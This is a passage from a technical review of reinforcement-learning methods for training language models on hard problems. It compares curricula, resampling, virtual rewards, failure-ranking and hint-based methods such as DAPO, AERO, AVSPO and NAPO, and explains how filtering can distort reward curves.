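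When training reached the 9×9 puzzles, the rollouts in 99.7% of DAPO's groups did not differ in correctness, compared with 54.7% under the schedule. If all the puzzles were equally hard, these shares would correspond to solve rates of about 0.0004 and 0.07. Part of the difference may arise because the schedule starts with easier 9×9 puzzles. The final gains were also concentrated on the easier puzzles, with 48% accuracy on the easiest 9×9 tier and 2% on the hardest.

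In the same study, a model trained on a schedule with only three levels, one for each grid size, solved 3 of the 256 test puzzles at 9×9 (1.2%) instead of 56. Li and colleagues conclude that the step from 6×6 to 9×9 was too large. That fits the theory, but accuracy on 4×4 puzzles also fell, from 89% to 65%, and a gap before 9×9 can't easily explain that. The model also solved exactly as many puzzles of each size as one trained with CurrReFT, a fixed schedule used as a baseline, so the two results may come from the same run. If so, the comparison changes the rule for moving to the next level as well as the size of the steps.

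Grade-school mathematics is a much easier starting point. In the GSM8K study with the 1,495 tracked problems, Li and colleagues also compared several ways of choosing problems for the same model. Their staged version trained the model first on problems it solved five to seven times out of eight, then moved to harder bands as progress levelled off. The table gives average test accuracy over three random seeds.

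| Training problems | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| All, standard GRPO | 64.4% |
| Always those solved 3 to 5 times out of 8 | 64.5% |
| All, in a fixed order from easy to hard | 65.2% |
| Staged, up to those solved 2 to 4 times out of 8 | 65.9% |
| Staged, after 100 more updates on those solved 1 to 3 times out of 8 | 64.1% |

The staged version beat the fixed order with every seed, but by only 3, 5 and 19 test problems out of 1,319. For the other methods, the table uses the best test score along each run, which slightly inflates their results. Still, the differences are tiny compared with those for Sudoku. We would expect this if the model could already solve most problems some of the time and had no large gap to cross.

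The drop in the last row may have come from noisier updates, or from the model getting worse at easier problems while it trained only on hard ones. A missing signal does not explain the drop, because groups with one to three correct answers out of eight still give a strong update.

Zhu and colleagues also attribute their results on invented stories to forgetting. With the total fixed at 220,000 training tasks, mixing all difficulties throughout worked better than going from easy to hard in three blocks, and three blocks worked better than six. They suggest that each change of block overwrites some earlier learning and uses up training while the model adapts. They ran each version once, so small differences could be chance, but the ranking was the same for both kinds of task they compared and both ways of increasing difficulty. The ranking is also compatible with the theory of Huang and colleagues,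 in which training on short chains keeps improving the shared skill after the model has mostly mastered those chains. A strict schedule ends that benefit when it moves on to longer chains.

A schedule can also save time without changing the final result. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) compares standard GRPO with three curricula that make problems easier by giving the model some of a teacher's guidance. By step 1,200, all four had reached broadly similar rewards on test problems without guidance, but the curricula got there sooner. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports a more lasting benefit from training near the limit of what the model can solve. Such training improved pass@256 more consistently than ordinary training, which lowered it for some combinations of model and test.

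Easy problems can also waste compute. For NVIDIA's model *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), the team removed every task that the model already solved in all its attempts, then gradually shifted the batches towards harder tasks. Random sampling favoured the easier tasks and left the model worse at the harder ones than this schedule did.

Removing easy problems is less safe when there is a gap above them. In the example with θ, suppose the trainer replaces the easy half with more hard problems once the model solves 99% of it. The model then needs about 1,650 more units to reach a solve rate of 0.1 on the hard problems. It needs only about 1,070 if the easy problems stay, because it still learns more from its rare failures on easy problems than from its even rarer successes on hard ones.

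## Does restoring the missing signal remove the plateau?

Researchers have also changed the training algorithm while keeping the problems the same, and each change can test the explanation. If all-wrong groups keep a problem on its plateau, giving those groups a signal should shorten the plateau. Just discarding them should not help with a problem that the model never solves.

Final test scores are a poor measure of whether restoring the signal removes the plateau, because a model can score higher just by becoming more reliable on problems it already solves now and then. Better measures are how soon the first success comes, how long the plateau lasts and how many problems become solvable. Most papers on these methods report mainly final test scores.

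### Discarding groups and drawing new ones

DAPO's dynamic sampling drops every zero-advantage group and keeps drawing problems until the batch contains only mixed groups. A problem the model always fails gets dropped each time, so it still contributes nothing. A rarely solved problem benefits a little, because the trainer gets through the dataset faster and returns to that problem after fewer steps. This shortens the problem's plateau in steps but not in rollouts.

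Refilling also requires many more rollouts when it would be most useful. If every problem had a solve rate of 0.001, DAPO's trainer would have to draw about 32,000 problems to find 512 mixed groups of 16. One step would then take roughly half a million rollouts, compared with 8,192 normally.

He et al. compared AVSPO, their method for giving zero-advantage groups a signal, with discarding and replacing those groups. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 500 problems, using three random seeds per method.

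| Method | MATH | GSM8K | Rollout cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 60.8% | 86.3% | none |
| GRPO | 65.0% | 65.3% | 1.0 |
| Discard only | 67.1% | 66.2% | 1.0 |
| Discard and refill, as in DAPO | 68.3% | 65.8% | 1.8 |
| AVSPO | 74.1% | 69.7% | 1.0 |

Discarding alone can hardly change the direction of an update, since the dropped groups contributed zero. It only gives the remaining groups more weight in the average, and the optimizer largely cancels changes in scale. The gain of 2.1 points on MATH may therefore be mostly chance.

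Every method left the model about 17 to 21 points worse on GSM8K's grade-school problems than before training, which is a reason for caution about the whole table. The runs also made only one pass through the 500 problems, so each problem had a single group, or none if the trainer stopped early to refill. The model therefore had no chance to fail a problem on several visits and then learn it, so this comparison can't show whether any method shortens that delay.

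A trainer can also choose problems that are likely to give mixed groups. *Prompt replay* (2026) keeps a buffer of problems with a strong learning signal and mixes them with new ones. Far fewer groups had zero advantage, and accuracy rose faster than with the baseline. It then levelled off and the baseline caught up, so the buffer sped up learning without raising the final accuracy.

### Sampling until the first success

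AERO, the method in Zhang and colleagues' *Train Less, Learn More*, moves rollouts from easy problems to hard ones. It allows an average of 16 rollouts per problem but starts with eight on each. If all eight fail, the problem gets two more at a time until one succeeds or the batch's shared budget runs out.

The trainer keeps one correct and one wrong attempt from each rescued problem. If it computes advantages on that pair, σ is 0.5, compared with 0.24 for one success in 16. Each rare success then has about twice the effect on the update, but the update's direction is noisier because there is only one failure to compare against.

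For problems that remain unsolved, the trainer replaces the observed success rate with

(c + 1)/(n + 2)

where c is the number of successes in n attempts. After eight failures this gives 0.1 instead of 0, so the wrong attempts get negative advantages. AERO therefore combines extra sampling with a push from failures.

| Share of training problems with no success | GRPO | DAPO | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|
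| 1.5-billion-parameter model | 33.6% | 34.5% | 26.1% |
| 7-billion-parameter model | 24.4% | 24.9% | 17.8% |

All three methods generated the same number of rollouts, so the DAPO runs seem to have discarded groups without sampling replacements. As the explanation predicts, discarding groups didn't reduce the share of unsolved problems.

AERO's lower share is harder to interpret, because extra attempts turn some unsolved problems into solved ones even if the model has learned nothing. On a problem with p = 0.03, for example, the model fails all of 16 attempts 61% of the time, but all of 28 attempts only 43% of the time.

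Tests with an equal number of attempts avoid this problem. On held-out mathematics, the smaller model's pass@8 was 61.2% with AERO, 60.9% with GRPO and 61.0% with DAPO. The larger model scored 70.0% with AERO and 68.6% with GRPO. So AERO found successes on more training problems, but this had little effect on how many new problems the models could solve. Its clearer benefit was using about half the computing per step, mainly because the trainer updated the model on 4.6 rollouts per problem instead of 16.

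### More attempts on hard problems

A larger group is the simplest way to make an all-wrong group less likely. In *CoScale-RL*, Chen and colleagues define an effective group size:

N̂(p) = N·[1 − p^N − (1−p)^N]

The effective size is the average number of rollouts per visit that receive a nonzero advantage when the trainer samples N. At p = 0.001, it is 0.06 for N = 8, about 24 for N = 160 and 205 for N = 512. It grows much faster than N, which makes large groups look efficient.

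The price of a success hasn't changed, however. To have a 50% chance of at least one success at p = 0.001, a trainer needs

ln 0.5 / ln 0.999 ≈ 693 rollouts

It makes no difference whether the rollouts come in one group or in 87 groups of eight, if the model doesn't change in between. The effective size also counts a rollout as useful however small its advantage. In a group with one success in 693, σ is 0.038, compared with 0.33 for one in eight. On average, a visit with 693 rollouts moves the log-odds about eight times as far as a visit with eight, but uses 87 times as many rollouts. This fits the key-and-hammer game, where larger groups did worse for the same total number of attempts.

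Chen and colleagues want large groups mainly for stable updates, and they don't use them on the hardest problems. They include a problem in reinforcement learning only once the model solves it at least 5% of the time. Until then, they provide more worked solutions for it.

Their controlled test used ten problems and a fixed total number of rollouts. One run trained on all ten with groups of 80 rollouts. The alternative divided the problems into four sets by difficulty, with groups of 40 for the easier sets and 160 for the harder ones. The alternative reached a higher pass@16, mainly because it learned two hard problems that the first run had failed.

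Two newly solved problems are the kind of result we need, but the test both enlarged the groups and trained the four sets separately. With separate training, updates on the easy problems could no longer interfere with the hard ones, and this may have contributed to the gain as much as the larger groups did.

### A push from failures alone

AVSPO adds made-up rewards to zero-advantage groups without sampling new attempts. It does this for every such group when they exceed a certain share of the batch, initially half. The trainer uses these virtual rewards only to calculate each group's mean and standard deviation.

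If the share is just over one half, an all-wrong group of eight gets six virtual rewards, evenly spaced from 0.1 down to 0.017. The mean becomes 0.025 and the standard deviation 0.034, so every real attempt, with its reward of 0, gets an advantage of −0.73, nearly twice the penalty for a wrong attempt in a group with one success. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the small size of the virtual rewards, as it does with a small format bonus.

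Such a penalty raises the solve rate on average. In the two-outcome model, while p is low, a problem's occasional mixed groups raise its log-odds by about 2.65p per visit, and the penalty adds about 0.73p. This shortens the plateau by about a fifth but doesn't remove it, because its length still grows like 1/p0.

The measured gains in accuracy are larger than this would suggest. Averaged over five seeds, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached 58.6% on the MATH test with GRPO, 63.2% when the trainer added virtual rewards only to all-wrong groups, and 67.2% when it added them to all-correct groups too. The full method passed 60% after 295 steps, while GRPO had not reached 60% by the end of training.

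He and colleagues also report that the share of all-wrong groups fell from 24.8% to 9.1% when only those groups got virtual rewards. When only all-correct groups got them, the share of all-correct groups fell from 15.2% to 4.2%, even though reinforcing correct answers should have made such groups more common. He and colleagues probably counted a group as uniform only if its rewards were still identical after the virtual ones were added. If so, both shares fell by construction, and neither measures how many problems the model learned to solve.

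### Does a failed group contain any information?

The main objection to these methods is that an all-wrong group doesn't show what the right answer is, so penalising such a group on a hard problem mostly moves probability from some wrong answers to others.

Failed attempts also contain a lot of good reasoning. In *EP-GRPO*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled answers to 500 MATH problems and had another language model grade every step without being shown whether the final answer was right. It graded 51.5% of the steps in failed attempts as correct. The grading may contain errors, but if roughly half of these steps are correct, penalizing them all equally discourages many sound ones.

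Mixed groups are partly protected against this because the positive and negative advantages largely cancel on an opening that correct and wrong attempts share. In an all-wrong group under AVSPO, every attempt gets the same negative advantage, so the update makes a shared opening less likely even if it was right.

An experiment by Zhu and colleagues supports the objection. As a control for their own method, they gave every attempt in an all-wrong group an advantage of −0.1. After training, the model's pass@8 on the 2024 AIME was about 26%, below both GRPO's 49% and the untrained model's 34%. An advantage of −1 lowered pass@256 on that test even more than −0.1 did.

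This conflicts with the gains from AVSPO, which also penalises all attempts in such a group equally. Problem difficulty may explain part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues trained on a harder collection, while He and colleagues chose problems of medium difficulty, where moving away from one answer could often lead to a correct one. But neither study tested the same penalty on both easy and hard problems, so this is a guess.

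### Ranking the failures

Zhu and colleagues' own method, NAPO, penalises some failures more than others. It uses their finding that, before a problem changes from unsolved to solved, the model tends to be more uncertain near the start of its failed attempts. For each attempt, the trainer calculates

d = average branching over the first 20% of tokens / average branching over all tokens

where branching is the exponential of the entropy, roughly the number of next tokens the model is seriously considering. Within an all-wrong group, the trainer rescales d to run from 0 to 1 and uses −d as the advantage. The attempt with the lowest d gets no penalty, and the one with the highest gets −1, however small the difference between them.

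Zhu and colleagues justify penalising the more promising-looking failures hardest by arguing that a model is easier to redirect where it is uncertain, because several alternatives are still likely. When it is nearly certain of a token, the gradient is close to zero and a penalty has little effect. However, the original finding compared failures on different problems, whereas NAPO ranks failures on the same problem. An uncertain opening might indicate an easier problem without indicating which attempt came closest to solving it.

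The table shows pass@256 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Math-Beyond is a test built to show whether reinforcement learning extends what a model can solve.

| Test | Untrained | GRPO | NAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 73.3% | 70.0% | 80.0% |
| AIME 2025 | 40.0% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| AMC 2023 | 100% | 97.5% | 97.5% |
| Math-Beyond | 39.8% | 33.7% | 35.9% |

NAPO's 10.0-point gain over GRPO on the 2024 AIME is three problems out of 30. NAPO solved two more problems than the untrained model on that test but fewer on Math-Beyond, so the results don't consistently show that it makes new problems solvable.

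Zhu and colleagues also report a measure closer to the time to first success, which is how many test problems each method had solved at least once. NAPO had solved more than GRPO during the first 50 steps, but the totals were similar later. Because the model didn't train on the test problems, the early lead reflects faster transfer, not an earlier end to the plateaus of the problems that got the new signal. We would also expect this pattern if the signal shortened the wait without changing which problems the model could eventually solve, but a single lucky attempt is enough to add a problem to these totals.

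The comparison with the uniform penalty is harder to explain. In a group of eight, NAPO's average penalty is at least one eighth, because one attempt always gets −1. The uniform penalty was smaller, at 0.1, but did far more harm. According to the argument about uncertainty, penalising confident failures should be wasteful but harmless. Either the ranking matters more than that argument suggests or the training runs differed by chance. Zhu and colleagues repeated the evaluation four times but trained each version only once. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, NAPO beat GRPO at pass@256 on the 2024 AIME, but on the 2025 AIME it scored 13.3% and GRPO scored 20.0%.

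Other methods use uncertainty differently. RL-ZVP gives individual tokens in zero-advantage groups a signal based on their entropy. LENS penalises a wrong answer more when the model is more confident in it, which is nearly the opposite of NAPO's ranking. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2026) tests both on top of GRPO. With RL-ZVP, the average score of Qwen3.5-0.8B on text tasks rose from 25.2 before training to 29.0 after, but this gain includes whatever GRPO would have achieved alone.

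*Beyond Entropy* (2026) isolates the signal better by training only on rollouts from zero-advantage groups. Its method, CPO, replaces entropy with an estimate of whether each token is correct. CPO scored 3.2% higher on average than RL-ZVP, which suggests that how the trainer assigns the signal matters, but the 3.2% gain is in final scores, not plateau length.

The strongest reply to the objection is to add information from outside the group. In *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, Chen and colleagues give another language model a reference solution and ask it to find the first error in each wrong attempt. An attempt with three correct steps out of five before the error then gets more reward than one that goes wrong immediately. Rewards within the group differ again, and the differences reflect progress towards a known solution. Chen and colleagues report that this helps most in early and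 middle training, when all-wrong groups are common, though not on every test. The partial-credit warm-up on the HAS puzzles worked on the same principle, and training with it produced a jump where training without it had made no progress.

### Hints and worked solutions

A trainer can also make a problem temporarily easier by adding a hint to the prompt. If the hint raises the solve rate from 0.001 to 0.2, the chance that a group of eight is mixed rises from 0.8% to 83%. The method depends on transfer, because the model still has to learn to solve the problem without the hint.

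Scaf-GRPO adds help of this kind to the prompt in stages, which He and colleagues describe as progressive scaffolding. *Zone of Proximal Policy Optimization* also puts a teacher model's help in the prompt, and contrasts this with methods such as ReLIFT, which fine-tunes the model directly on a teacher's solutions to the hardest problems. With ReLIFT, the 0.8-billion-parameter model scored 28.1 on text tasks and 46.9 on image tasks, compared with 29.0 and 45.8 with RL-ZVP. The two methods scored about the same even though a teacher's solutions contain far more information than the token entropy RL-ZVP uses. However, these scores are averages over many tasks, so a few newly solved hard problems could easily go unnoticed.

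Guidance has a clearer effect on speed. The guided curricula in *Unlocking the Unsolvable* saved time, which suggests that guidance shortens the plateau, at least for the average problem.

*CoScale-RL* reports the most direct test on a single problem. Chen and colleagues picked a 2025 AIME problem that Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had failed in all 4,096 attempts. They fine-tuned the model on 50 correct solutions written by QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model, after which it solved the problem in 7 of 512 attempts (about 1.4%). They then trained it with GRPO on this problem alone, using groups of 512, and after 50 steps the solve rate was 80%.

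The trainer used no other problems in those 50 steps, so the rise must have come from the problem's own successes. This is good evidence that a single problem can go quickly from rarely to usually solved once successes are common enough. Each group would have contained about seven successes at the start, so there was no wait for a lucky first success. The rise took 25,600 attempts.

The fine-tuning made all-wrong groups rare by raising the starting solve rate, p0. It didn't give a signal to the groups that were still all wrong. Given the 4,096 failures, p0 was probably below 0.0007 before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning raised it about 20-fold or more. If plateau length grows like 1/p0, this cut the plateau to about a twentieth of its length or less, a much larger reduction than the one fifth that we calculated for AVSPO.

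The model could already solve some of eight variants with different numbers, so it had not just memorised the answer. After 80 more steps of training on the variants, it solved them more than 80% of the time. Chen and colleagues tested only this one problem, which they chose because it was hard, so we don't know how often 50 solutions would be enough.

### When filtering changes the reward curve

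Discarding groups can also distort the reward curve. If the code drops zero-advantage groups before it averages the rewards, only mixed groups appear in the plot. With groups of eight, a mixed group has between one and seven successes, so the plotted reward lies between 0.125 and 0.875. A model stuck at a solve rate of 0.001 on every problem would show a steady reward of about 0.125.

For problems with solve rate p, the average reward in mixed groups is

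(p − p^G)/(1 − p^G − (1−p)^G)

When problems differ in difficulty, each one is weighted in proportion to how often it gives a mixed group. The table shows three invented cases with groups of eight.

| What changes | True mean reward | Plotted mean reward |
|---|---|---|
| Half the problems stay at 0.5, and the rest rise from 0.001 to 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.50 | 0.50 to 0.50 |
| 98% remain unsolvable, and 2% rise from 0.1 to 0.9 | 0.002 to 0.018 | 0.18 to 0.82 |
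| Half the problems stay at 0.1, and the rest rise from 0.9 to 0.999 | 0.50 to 0.55 | 0.50 to 0.19 |

In the first case, half the dataset goes from almost never solved to solved half the time, but the plot shows no change. In the second, the plot shows a large jump, although only one problem in fifty has improved. In the third, the model improves, but the plot looks like a collapse because the easy problems have dropped out of the average.

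Methods that change the sampling can cause a similar problem. If AERO's trainer computed the average after selecting attempts, each rescued problem would count as 0.5, because AERO keeps one success and one failure. With hints, the training reward measures how well the model does with help.

A team can recover the true average if it also records the share of groups that were all correct and the share that were mixed:

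true mean = all-correct share + mixed share × plotted mean

In He and colleagues' GRPO run, 15.2% of groups were all-correct and 60% were mixed. With those shares, a plotted reward of 0.50 would correspond to a true average of 0.45. If the all-correct share later rose to 40% and the mixed share fell to 50%, the same plotted reward would correspond to a true average of 0.65.
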